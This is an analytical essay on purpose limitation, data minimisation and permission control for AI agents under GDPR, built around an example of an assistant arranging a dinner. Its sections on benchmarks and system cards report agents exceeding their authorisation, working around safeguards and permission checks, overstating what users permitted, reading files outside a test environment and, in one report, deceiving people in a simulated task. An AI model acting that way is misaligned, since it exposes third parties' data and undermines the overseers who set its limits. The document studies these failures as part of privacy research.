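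Researchers asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 permission questions about scenarios in areas such as health, travel and finance. They could choose to share always, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. In five of the questions, the imaginary assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

The permission assistant combines a language model, which is given the user's earlier decisions, with a program that finds people who have answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have shared 15.2% of what users refused and withheld 14.8% of what they allowed. When it answered only requests for which it was highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Without any earlier decisions from the user, its accuracy was 66.9%.

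These figures cover only the answers "always" and "never". The researchers left "ask me next time" out of the prediction test, though it made up more than half of the answers when the data was necessary for the task. The assistant's good results therefore come only from questions where people were willing to set a permanent rule, and many people evidently preferred to decide case by case.

The design also predicts what the user would be willing to share, which may include data that the task doesn't require. If a user has always said yes, the assistant will learn to say yes. The user's preference also doesn't settle anything for Ana, and the assistant has no answers from her to learn from. It would be sensible to use such predictions as a veto. If the user would probably refuse, the agent should not open the source, but a predicted yes would not establish that opening it is necessary. Wu and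 colleagues leave enforcement to other systems, so their assistant does not control what happens to the data after the user shares it.

### After the agent has read the data

All three designs control whether an agent may take a step, but none tracks the information afterwards. Even if the user disconnects the mailbox after the dinner, Ana's diagnosis may remain in a summary, a saved note or another agent's instructions. Zhou and Zhang warn that a stored result can remain after access to its source ends.

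Information-flow control is a separate family of methods that governs how a system uses and releases data after access. Typically, a label stays with each piece of information as it moves through the system. A developer could let a person's dietary needs reach a booking form but not a search engine. This works only if the labels are accurate and stay attached when a language model rewrites the text.

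*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits what an agent can keep, because an agent may need to inspect much more than it needs to retain. For example, to answer "Do I have a meeting reminder?", the agent may have to inspect a notification that contains the sender's name, a telephone number and an office address, but it needs to keep only the yes or no answer.

Their system uses a small language model that receives the user's request but none of the data. The model proposes which facts the task requires, and ordinary software turns the proposal into a strict program that specifies what the system may extract, how it may combine the results and what it may pass on. If the evidence is ambiguous, the system leaves the result blank rather than releasing more text. For the dinner, it might extract "needs gluten-free food: yes" from Ana's message and drop the workshop, the hospital stay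 and the name of the disease.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 cases in three agent frameworks. It met the privacy standard in 99.6% of them and completed the task in 83.3%. The best of the other methods with strong privacy protection achieved both in only 55.8%. This is the most promising result for compatible use, but the guarantees depend on the program matching what the user meant, which the system cannot ensure. They also cover only what enters the agent's saved records, so a separate safeguard has to keep a saved detail such as "needs gluten-free food" out of a staffing decision.

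### Asking for more during a task

An agent cannot know everything it will need when it starts, so a strict initial limit would make it fail often. A loose one would let it read almost anything. Zhou and Zhang say that the initial grant should leave room for useful discovery while limiting the actions that can follow. They mention a system called Progent that requires approval before a policy expands. Combining that idea with the certificates and the legal test of necessity gives a procedure for widening access:

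1. The agent names the source it wants, the part it needs and the decision that the information would affect.
2. A separate program, which the agent cannot alter, compares the request with the user's task and the organisation's limits. It checks whether the agent has tried a narrower source and whether asking someone would work as well.
3. The program grants access to the smallest useful part for a short time, refuses, or refers the question to the user.
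4. The system logs the request, the reason, the outcome and what the agent received.

For the dinner with Ana, the assistant could start with the user's free and busy hours, a keyword search that returns single sentences from Ana's messages, a restaurant listings site, and permission to book one table and send one invitation. Suppose every evening next week turns out to be busy. The run might then continue like this:

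| Request | Agent's reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the evening appointments | One of them might be movable | Referred: the user is asked which evening could be freed, and the names stay hidden |
| The full message containing "I can't eat there any more" | "There" may be a restaurant on the shortlist | Granted for that message only |
| The thread headed "Some news" | It may affect what Ana can afford | Refused: the assistant can ask the user for a price limit |
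| A web search for Ana's name and "gluten-free" | It may lead to places she likes | Refused: the assistant can search for gluten-free restaurants without her name |
| A search for Ana's restaurant reviews | The user wants somewhere she will like | Referred: the user can describe her tastes, offer to ask her, or confirm a search of one review site |
| A permanent note of her diet | It would save time before the next dinner | Refused: the task ends with this dinner |

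The last request is to keep information rather than read it. If the procedure covered only new sources, the assistant could save the note without asking anyone.

The program has to consider the agent's reason without letting text the agent has just read expand the agent's access. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that can inform a decision from information that can grant authority. Ana's sentence about the restaurant can inform the decision because it helps explain why the assistant is requesting the whole message. If another email said, "This assistant may read everything about Ana," the program should not treat that sentence as permission.

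The agent could also make 50 small requests, each plausible, and end up with most of the mailbox. The program therefore needs to check the total as well as the latest request. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history and a budget for each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions.

Judging an agent's reasons is the hardest part to automate. Noyan found that a small model could predict permissions about as well as a much larger one, which suggests that supervision could take little compute. But Noyan limits that conclusion to judging a user's request. A program that judges an agent's reasons has to evaluate the output of a model that may be more capable than itself, so it should give more weight to what it can verify in the log than to the agent's explanation.

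### Users who approve everything

Referring a request to the user helps only if the user thinks about it. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 97% of participants shared data that a task didn't need at least once. When the imaginary assistant led them to believe that unneeded data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Even when they recognised that it was unnecessary, they shared it in more than a third of cases. They were more careful with some data, such as social security numbers, which they often withheld even when a task required them.

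Participants also became more cautious when they saw the assistant make mistakes. The proportion who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% when all the data was necessary to 25.6% when some was unnecessary. A user whose agent usually works well may therefore pay less attention to its requests, including the occasional bad one.

More prompts would probably make reflexive approval more common. The procedure should ask the user a question only when the user has information the software lacks, such as which evening could be free. Users have to think to answer "Which evening could you move?", but they are likely to say yes to "Allow access to calendar details?" by reflex. A prompt should also offer the less intrusive choice beside the request, and it should not describe the data as necessary until that has been established. Approval should expire when the task ends.

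Even an attentive user cannot consent for Ana, so the provider also needs to block some information gathering even if the user approves it, such as an agent's attempt to find out whether a job applicant is pregnant. These limits apply only to what the provider's software does, though users may still find them paternalistic when they own the account and could read the messages themselves.

### Errors in both directions

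People notice at once when an agent lacks a permission it needs, because the task fails or the agent interrupts them. They may not notice when an agent has a permission it doesn't need, even though this exposes information. If a company ran 1,000 tasks a day at the error rates of Noyan's small classifier, about 230 agents would receive a permission they didn't need and about 210 would lack one they needed. The company would hear complaints about the 210 but not the 230, so it would have a strong incentive to loosen the settings, even though doing so would expose more information.

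Tightening the settings can also block useful work. When Noyan required 80% confidence for every permission, the average risk from unnecessary grants fell by a third, but the proportion of tasks lacking something they needed rose from 21% to 27%. Zhu and Wang rescored their records with stricter checks and found that these would have eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15.

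No single setting suits every source. Noyan requires more confidence for riskier permissions, which is a good start, but the tiers measure security risk to a company. A provider that cared about Ana would also consider how sensitive the information is to her and how easily the agent could do without it. It could then refuse doubtful requests for the thread about her job more readily than those about an allergy.

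### Which duty each control serves

Each of these controls helps with part of the law, and each leaves something for a person to decide.

| Legal element | Controls that help | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose specification | Limits for the deployment, and a certificate written before the agent starts | Whether the purpose is legitimate and specific enough, and whether the certificate matches what the user meant |
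| Necessity | Permissions for each task, narrow searches and the procedure for widening access | How good a result has to be, and whether a less intrusive method is workable |
| Compatible use | Purpose labels, information-flow control, limits on what the agent saves, and separate memories | Whether a new purpose is close enough to the old one, and what Ana could reasonably expect |
| Accountability | A log that links each request to its reason, its outcome and the data released | Whether the reasons are convincing, and who corrects the system when they are not |

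The table omits predicted preferences because they establish none of these elements. They can reduce the number of questions a user has to answer, and a predicted refusal can be a reason not to access a source.

Compatible use has the weakest technical support. Software can carry a label from Ana's email to a saved note, but someone has to decide which uses the label covers. Tschantz and colleagues' planning-based definition of purpose could help test whether an action contributes to a task, but it would not show whether the task is a fair use of her information.

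For accountability, Zhu and Wang link the user's request, the certificate, the tool call and the outcome in one record. They suggest storing identifiers and hashes (short codes computed from a text) where possible, so that the log doesn't become another copy of sensitive messages. They measure a log's completeness only by whether every field is present. Hahn and Alva suggest more demanding questions for testing a system before launch, such as whether the agent accesses data outside the task or retains information unnecessarily, and whether the organisation can reconstruct what the agent accessed and why.

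Zhou and Zhang add that evaluators should examine what unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what an agent did. If the assistant read only six sentences but had access to all 20,000 messages, its log would look good even though the provider had given it far too much access.

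## Whether agents keep to the task when they judge for themselves

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but within them the agent still chooses what to open and whom to tell. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) examines whether agents stay within the scope their users granted in plain words when no software enforces it and nobody is attacking the agents. Researchers have tested this with invented mailboxes, patient records and bank accounts. Many rely on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity to decide what an agent should have done.

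### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) holds that information should flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, whether or not it is secret. *Say Something Else* (2026) gives the example of a detail that is fine to share with a close friend but risky to share with a manager.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). All five must fit the norms. Suppose the assistant tells the restaurant that Ana, a guest, needs a gluten-free meal. The assistant is the sender, the restaurant is the recipient, Ana is the data subject, the type of information is a dietary need, and the transmission principle is that the restaurant uses it only to prepare her food. Most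 people would probably accept that flow. They might object if the recipient were a search company, if the information were her diagnosis, or if the restaurant could keep it for marketing.

A test also needs norms. Some researchers have derived them by translating legislation into formal logic, and others by asking people to judge short scenarios. The designer then writes a task, fills an imaginary mailbox or calendar, and labels the facts in it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) labels some facts that the agent must share to be useful and others that it must not share. It scores both so that an agent cannot do well by refusing to act.

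Contextual integrity usually leads to the same conclusion as purpose limitation. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) even includes incompatible purposes in its definition of a violation. But the conclusions can differ, because purpose limitation starts from the purpose the controller specified, while contextual integrity starts from the norms of the setting.

Suppose the consulting firm tells clients from the outset that it uses their correspondence to brief staff before meetings, including on personal circumstances that could affect the work. Ana later tells her contact, in confidence, that she has lost her job, and the assistant includes this in a briefing for the contact's manager. The firm has a good defence under purpose limitation, because it used the message for a purpose it specified in advance. It would still need a legal basis and would have to show that the news was necessary for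 the briefing. Passing on the news violates contextual integrity, however, because Ana shared it in confidence and the firm's notice does not change what people expect when they confide in someone.

### What agents read

Information also flows when an agent reads, and the GDPR counts retrieval as processing, but many tests score only what an agent sends out. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined what ten agents received from their tools in 1,182 invented cases, in fields such as healthcare, finance and education.

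The requirements of each task were set beforehand. An item counted as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, which is close to the CJEU's test of necessity. In one case, the agent needs two laboratory values from a patient's record. It can request only those two fields, or request every field and also receive the patient's national identity number and home address.

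The agents received sensitive data they did not need in 7% to 52% of cases. These rates are out of date, since the newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents that completed more tasks generally received unnecessary data more often. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 received unnecessary data in 21% of cases, compared with 52% for Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that an agent can be capable without gathering too much.

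Confidentiality warnings inside the data did not reliably stop agents from revealing sensitive facts. After each task, the researchers asked the agent about a sensitive fact. Five of the ten agents were noticeably more likely to reveal it when the data contained a warning, and only three were noticeably less likely.

The wording of a request also has a large effect on whether agents keep to the task. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and travel, with six tools in each area. They wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of the requests without changing which tools the tasks required. For example, "check my balance" requires one look-up, but an agent might also retrieve the user's transactions and card details.

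All seven models called more tools than necessary on average. With precise requests they called almost exactly the right number, but with vague ones they called about 2.7 times as many as they needed. This is good evidence for purpose specification, because stating the task more narrowly reduced access without any change to the software.

The researchers suggest an explanation based on the costs of two mistakes. Suppose an unnecessary call costs *c*⁺ and missing a necessary one costs *c*⁻. An agent that minimises expected cost will make a call whenever the probability that it is necessary exceeds

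*c*⁺ / (*c*⁺ + *c*⁻).

If missing a necessary call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the threshold for making a call is a 10% chance that it is necessary, so the agent will make many calls that are probably unnecessary. A vague request leads to more of these calls because more of the tools reach that threshold. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and do not claim that the models actually perform this calculation.

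*OverAct* records which tools a model calls, not what they return, and its test is based on a very literal reading of each request. To check whether that reading was too strict, the researchers had people judge 340 of the extra calls. They considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. For vague requests, the unwanted share was 64%, so some of what the test counts as excess is help that a user might appreciate.

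Agents can also exceed a task by using forbidden tools, enlarging the task or continuing after it should have ended. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for all of these behaviors on 648 tasks. Each task had a permitted route that was meant to be sufficient and a tempting, unpermitted shortcut. In one task, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact's record. An agent that oversteps searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

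Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five models from the Qwen family completed at least 90% of the tasks, but overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Collecting too much data was the most common form of overstepping in nearly every model, and it tended to happen in the first half of a run. For the three models that overstepped most, tasks that led to overstepping at least once did so in roughly five out of six runs.

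Most of the tasks did not require overstepping, since at least one run succeeded without it in 86% of those analysed. But the rates do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting. They normally kept a task only if agents took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. A person who reviewed 20 of the finished tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. The scoring also misses any overreach that the designers did not foresee, so it may undercount overreach by more inventive models.

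### What agents disclose

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, but only on disclosure. It ran 12 agents on 936 office and personal tasks using applications such as Gmail, Slack and a calendar. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send the hiring manager an update on a candidate. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a background check among the files and unnecessarily included it in the update.

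To set the norms, the researchers had a language model judge each disclosure while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy. They kept a fact as protected only if all three found its disclosure inappropriate, and then had a model check it against the text of a relevant law. Human reviewers largely agreed with the results.

The agents completed 94% to 99% of the tasks but disclosed at least one protected fact in 32.5% to 94.4% of them. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest. Claude Opus 5's rate also varied with the agent framework, from 32.5% in one to 43.6% in another. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

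These rates are high partly because the researchers rewrote requests in ways known to encourage leaks, such as asking for a briefing that could stand on its own, and kept only tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. The differences between agents are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

On average, agents leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit card details. Calendars had the highest leakage rate of any source. An assistant arranging dinner handles preferences, bookings and a calendar, so it works mostly with information that agents protect badly. Agents leaked medical information less often, which is somewhat reassuring about Ana's diagnosis but not about her job.

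*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) found a similar problem in earlier tests of web agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models, which were prone to using sensitive information a task did not need. The test measured the agents' use of information, not how much they had read. Observing agents at work gave a more realistic picture than asking models questions about privacy.

Memory gives agents more opportunities to make this mistake. CIMemories, a test from 2025, gives a model stored facts about an invented user, then sets tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. A fact that belongs in one message may be inappropriate in another. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), leading models of the time disclosed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. Because the test supplies the memories, it again measures only disclosure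 and cannot show whether the assistant should have saved the note about Ana.

### Training models to withhold

Developers can try to improve a model's judgement through training. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) argues that this is needed because useful and private information are often mixed together, so strictly separating them may not be feasible. An agent booking a medical treatment may need to share the patient's name and a doctor's referral, but the files that contain these details may also contain a lot of information that the clinic should not receive.

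One method is to use reinforcement learning to reward a model for sharing what a task needs and withholding the rest. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that Lan and colleagues did this with a small set of invented examples and substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while maintaining task performance.

The improvement may not last as memories accumulate. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on CIMemories as the number of tasks grew. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the facts at least once, and a version trained with the earlier reinforcement learning method had disclosed about 21%. A new method, in which the model learns from its own outputs, kept the figure below 5%. These results come from one model, and larger ones may respond differently.

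Training can also make a model worse at keeping to the task. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to be helpful might volunteer irrelevant private details from memory, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application, even though the training data looked harmless. A company that adapts a model for its own assistant should therefore repeat the privacy tests afterwards.

These methods reward a model for what it leaves out of its messages. An assistant could read ten years of Ana's emails, mention none of them and receive a perfect score. To teach data minimisation, developers would also have to penalise unnecessary look-ups, using a record of tool calls like the one in *PrivacyPeek*.

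### What the developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes how the company tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, before release. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. An outside tester also observed the model reading files beyond its test environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

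Anthropic reports that in the cases of overreach it found through monitoring, the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. Cao and colleagues give the same explanation for overreach in their tests. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation. An organisation would therefore do better to check authorisation in software than to rely on the model to recognise a false claim.

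OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to take potentially harmful actions, such as obtaining excessive access. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a comparison of security work in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

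A fall to zero in one test does not show that a model will stay within bounds elsewhere, and OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Transformer, a publication on AI, quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who sees such drops as a sign of "papering over specific problems". Transformer also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute observed Astra acting outside its permitted scope and deceiving people in a simulated security task.

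The 0.01% rate is far below the 43% to 61% that Cao and colleagues found, but the two figures come from different models and count different things. Anthropic looked for circumvention of safeguards across a large volume of real work, whereas Cao and colleagues counted unnecessary access in tasks designed to tempt an agent. An assistant that searches a connected mailbox far too widely has not circumvented a safeguard, so this kind of monitoring would have little reason to flag it. A system card could therefore report a very low rate even if the model did a lot of unnecessary reading.

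### What restraint costs

If agents read too much because their instructions aren't good enough, telling them to read less should help. *OverAct* tested five ways of doing this. Without any of them, the seven models called, on average, about 1.7 times as many tools as they needed.

| Instruction | Tools called, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of necessary tools called |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on an exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
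| Ask for clarification | 1.09 | 74% |
| Minimise access to data | 1.18 | 86% |
| Keep to the explicit scope of the request | 1.42 | 89% |
| Restate the user's intention first | 1.74 | 96% |

The exact list worked best, but somebody had to know in advance which tools the task required. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added, and still called about the same share of the necessary ones. An approximate list therefore protects much less than an exact one.

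The result for clarification looks worse than it is, because when a model asked a question instead of acting, the test counted it as having called no tools. A real user could have answered, and the agent could then have finished the task.

The researchers also had models review their planned calls. Asking a model only to justify each call increased the excess slightly, apparently because the model treated a reason as permission. Asking it to justify the calls and then remove the unjustified ones reduced unnecessary exposure of personal data by 43%, but the share of necessary tools it called also fell, from 94% to 89%. Any procedure that lets an agent request wider access should therefore include a real chance of refusal.

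Sometimes an agent avoids reading too much only because it gets little done. Cao and colleagues tested software that makes a model plan its work before carrying it out. With one Qwen model, the share of runs that overstepped fell from 61% to 8%, but the success rate among runs that stayed within bounds also fell, from 94% to 23%. A provider that advertises a low rate of overreach should therefore also publish how many tasks its agent completes.

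Other results suggest that agents can show restraint with little loss of success. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93% of the runs in which it stayed within bounds, compared with 92% of all runs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that showing agents labels for each tool's level of power increased the share of tasks they completed without an overpowered tool by up to 32.4 percentage points. Unlike an exact list, these labels do not require anyone to predict what a particular task will need.

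Filtering information before the agent receives it is also promising. *Minim* (2026) removes unnecessary parts of web pages on the user's side. It kept about 95% of the elements critical to the task and cut a measure of sensitive exposure to about a tenth of what it was with full pages. Shorter pages might also improve agents' work, since models recall information less accurately as their context fills up. But *Minim*'s figures measure what remained on the page, not how many tasks the agents completed, and losing one essential button could make a task impossible.

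Withholding information can also backfire if the agent still needs it. In experiments in *GapLeak* (2026), agents that lacked a necessary fact turned to sources they were not authorised to use, and manipulated websites then induced them to disclose what they had found. Telling agents to use as little access as possible only partly solved this problem and made them less successful at their tasks. In the dinner example, blocking the assistant's access to the mailbox would work better if the user also told it that one guest needs gluten-free food, because it would then have less reason to look for that information elsewhere.

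## Whether purpose limitation is too vague to work

Agents read more than they need when users give them vague requests. Several legal scholars think purpose limitation has a similar weakness, because a controller can describe its purpose so loosely that the rule hardly restricts it. Most of them wrote about "big data" before today's agents existed, but their objections apply to agents at least as well. Big data is the practice of collecting huge amounts of information and searching it for unpredicted patterns.

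### The critics' argument

No single critic makes the whole case. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A rule guides conduct only if people can fix the meaning of its central term in advance.
2. Nobody can fix the purposes of an open-ended system in advance.
3. Controllers can write broad purposes at little cost.
4. People who apply the compatibility test to the same facts reach different answers.
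5. Purpose limitation therefore constrains controllers very little.

Koops (2014), in *The trouble with European data protection law*, comes closest to the first premise. Koops calls the law a dead letter, partly because organisations struggle to apply its open terms, and cites official Dutch evaluations. One from 2007 criticised the vagueness of the Dutch act's key concepts, and one from 2008 found that courts and industry bodies had so far done little to turn them into practical rules. Researchers had reached similar conclusions about the previous Dutch act in 1995.

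The second premise is the core of the big data critique. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016), in *Regime Change?*, argue that the value of data is unclear when a company collects it and emerges only through repeated reuse. Zarsky (2017), in *Incompatible*, likewise finds the GDPR's treatment of purpose specification incompatible with the prospects of big data analysis. Minssen, Fenwick and Jurcys (September 2026), in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, extend the point to agents. They think purpose limitation becomes "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent beforehand.

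On the third premise, Koops says that controllers define their own purposes, "with usually less than razor-sharp precision", and can then easily argue that whatever they do is necessary. Moerel and Prins explain how this came about in *On the Death of Purpose Limitation*. An airline needs a passenger's name and date of birth to sell a ticket, so its purpose objectively limits what it may ask for. But the maker of a smart home appliance designs the service around the data, so its purpose justifies whatever it wanted to collect.

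Moerel and Prins also support the fourth premise. European law has separate tests for whether a purpose is legitimate, whether the controller has a legal basis and whether a later use is compatible with the original purpose. Each test requires a full assessment of the circumstances. Moerel and Prins say that, in their experience of teaching and advising companies, most people miss the differences between the tests.

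### Whether the meaning has to be fixed in advance

Many legal duties have no fixed meaning. For example, drivers must adapt their speed to the conditions, and doctors must take reasonable care. Nobody can list every case, but people know the obvious ones, and courts and professional bodies gradually settle many of the rest. The first premise is therefore too strong. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that an open standard guides people only if somebody fills in the detail. The Dutch evaluations suggest that nobody had filled in enough of it, but they don't show that doing so is impossible.

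Koops's position is more moderate than the phrase "dead letter" suggests. Koops admits to exaggerating for effect and accepts that the law works reasonably well for a small database that one organisation uses for a clear purpose. Among other remedies, Koops suggests returning to a few basic principles, such as those in the OECD Guidelines, which include purpose specification. That would make the law shorter but no less open to interpretation. Koops objects to the mass of detailed rules at least as much as to vague ones.

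The most developed defence of an open standard comes from von Grafenstein (2018), in *The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws*. Von Grafenstein concluded that the rule protects people efficiently and can even help companies innovate, provided that lawmakers combine it with co-regulation, in which companies help to write detailed standards within a legal framework. Von Grafenstein had also helped more than 100 startups with legal problems and noticed that their founders couldn't predict the next month. This seems to support the critics, since a founder who can't foresee the product can hardly specify what its data is for. But on this view, specifying a purpose helps a company discover risks, because writing down what it will do with data shows it what could go wrong.

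The risks also indicate how much detail a purpose needs. According to a policy brief by HIIG (2016), the Berlin internet research institute where von Grafenstein did this work, the level of detail depends on which fundamental rights the processing endangers. When the consulting firm's assistant books Ana's dinner, a mistake mostly affects her privacy and her evening. When it helps choose outside consultants for a project and Ana is a candidate, a mistake could also mean that she loses work because of an illness, so the firm would need to state much more precisely which facts the assistant may consider. Two assessors could still disagree about which rights are at risk, but they would be discussing the effects on Ana instead of the meaning of "specified".

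In *Purpose definition as a crucial step for determining the legal basis*, Becker and colleagues (2024) use the GDPR's text to derive concrete requirements for specifying a purpose, then apply them to the reuse of personal data in scientific research. Research is a demanding test because scientists often can't say at the outset what they will want to study later.

This defence is vulnerable because it depends on standards that somebody still has to write. Koops notes that experts dispute how well industry codes of conduct have worked. For agents, the UK regulator's code was still unpublished in mid-November 2026.

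### What a recorded task changes

Mayer-Schönberger and Padova illustrate the second premise with Duolingo, a language-learning app that records its users' answers. Its engineers noticed that Spanish speakers learning English made steady progress until one lesson and then became confused. Moving that lesson later in the course greatly improved the results. Nobody had suspected the problem when the company designed the data collection.

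The engineers in the example could not have predicted their finding, but they could still have stated a purpose, such as "finding out where learners get stuck, so that we can reorder the lessons." That purpose would have covered the discovery and excluded selling the answers to employers. The critics have a stronger case when a company combines data from many sources without any question in mind, because it then has no purpose to state.

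Limiting data may also harm performance less than critics suppose. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck cite studies of personalised search, machine translation and image recognition in which each additional batch of data improved the results less than the one before. They caution that a system that works almost as well on average with less data might still become noticeably worse for some groups.

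An agent is given its task before it reads the data, whereas big data projects collect data first and find uses for it later. For example, the user asks the assistant to arrange dinner with Ana before it opens the mailbox. Nobody knows in advance which steps the assistant will take, but the law does not require the controller to specify every step. The controller must specify its own purpose, not the software's intent, and can do so before the agent starts. The objection raised by Minssen, Fenwick and Jurcys is therefore mostly about predicting behaviour, which matters more for necessity and safeguards than for purpose.

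A recorded task also makes compliance easier to check. Biega and Finck complain that outsiders have virtually no means of checking whether companies' published purposes match what they do. A shopping site's customers have no record of its profiling to compare with its privacy notice, but someone reviewing an agent can compare its activity log with the user's request.

So a recorded task weakens the second premise considerably, but only if the task is reasonably specific. "Somewhere she will like" leaves a lot open, and "keep an eye on anything important" leaves even more. Minssen, Fenwick and Jurcys also describe agents that revise their own goals. If an agent may replace its goal without asking anyone, the original request records only its first goal. A controller can forbid this, but must do so before the run starts.

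The record of a task does not help define the provider's own purposes, above all training. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, doubt that "machine learning" can be a specific purpose, because it names a technique and people need to be able to foresee what a company will do with their data. They propose treating data preparation, training, validation, testing and use as legally distinct stages, any of which may change the purpose. A provider would then have to say what it is training a model to do.

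In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose attaching a purpose to the trained model as well. They want to close a gap they see in both the GDPR and the AI Act, to make companies accountable and prevent harm to groups of people. For example, a supplier might train a model on thousands of dinner bookings to predict which guests will cancel, and an insurer might then pay to use it to identify unreliable customers. Deleting the booking records would not stop that use, but a purpose attached to the model could. The idea suits specialised models best. Customers buy a general-purpose model because it has many uses, so a limit would probably have to apply to each product that a company builds on it.

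### What a broad purpose costs

Biega and Finck defend purpose limitation but concede much of the third premise. They describe purpose specification as largely an exercise in skilled legal drafting. A video service that gives its purpose as "improve user experience" fails the test, but it would very likely pass if it wrote "provide personalized video recommendations" instead, without changing anything else. They also cite a Belgian school that emailed all its parents with every address visible. The regulator found a breach of Article 5(1)(b) because informing the parents did not require sharing their addresses. Biega and Finck wonder whether the school could have avoided the breach by adding "networking between parents" to its purposes.

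However, precise wording limits what a controller can do with the data later. Biega and Finck consider compatible use a much stronger practical constraint than specification. A shop that collects an address for billing can't then use it to recommend products by location. A controller that wants to keep its options open therefore has a reason to stay vague, and whether it is penalized for this depends on regulators. In 2014 the Dutch regulator rejected "the provision of the Google service" as too unspecific and ordered Google to stop. Later fines and settlements show that vagueness can be expensive, but only for companies that are investigated.

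The best measurement of how companies state their purposes in practice is a study of third-party cookies by Fouad, Santos and colleagues, *On Compliance of Cookie Purposes with the Purpose Specification Principle*. A company other than the visited website places these cookies in the browser and can use them to follow people from site to site. In February 2019, nine months after the GDPR began to apply, the researchers' software visited 84,658 pages on the 10,000 most popular domains and collected 20,218 third-party cookies. For each cookie, it then searched Google for the cookie policy of the company that had set it and looked for the cookie's name in the results.

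| Result | Cookies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 20,218 | 100% |
| Named in any policy the software found | 2,598 | 12.85% |
| Described in a table | 997 | 5% |

Fouad and colleagues conclude that 95% of the cookies failed the purpose specification principle. But they counted a purpose as explicit only if it appeared in a table, because they wanted software to be able to audit it. A clear sentence in a paragraph would have failed, although the law does not require tables. The software also read only the first page of search results. The 95% therefore measures how many purposes an automated auditor could not check, and the share that broke the law may be lower.

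The descriptions that did appear in tables are more damning. Five of the ten most common gave the purpose as "Pending", followed by technical details such as the expiry date, and another consisted of the column headings. These six made up about three quarters of the top ten's appearances.

These results support the claim that companies could neglect their purposes with little consequence, but not the claim that the rule is vague. The maker of a cookie knows what the cookie does, so the companies could not argue that their system was too open-ended to have a specific purpose. Assessors would also agree that "Pending" is not a purpose.

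Fouad and colleagues want data protection authorities to publish a standard list of purposes, with one assigned to each cookie in a form that software can read. Von Grafenstein also favours standard purposes. For agents, "book a restaurant" could be an entry that everyone understands to cover the date, the number of guests and their dietary restrictions, but not their health records. Fouad and colleagues warn that if the options are too many and too narrow, people tend to choose "other" and write their own text, which brings back the original problem.

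Biega and Finck explore a more ambitious remedy, tying a purpose to a measurable result so that somebody could test a claim such as "improving the service". A supplier that wants to learn from past dinners would have to say which function it will improve and by how much, for example by reducing the share of restaurant bookings that users later change from 10% to 8%. Data that did not help reach the target would fall outside the purpose.

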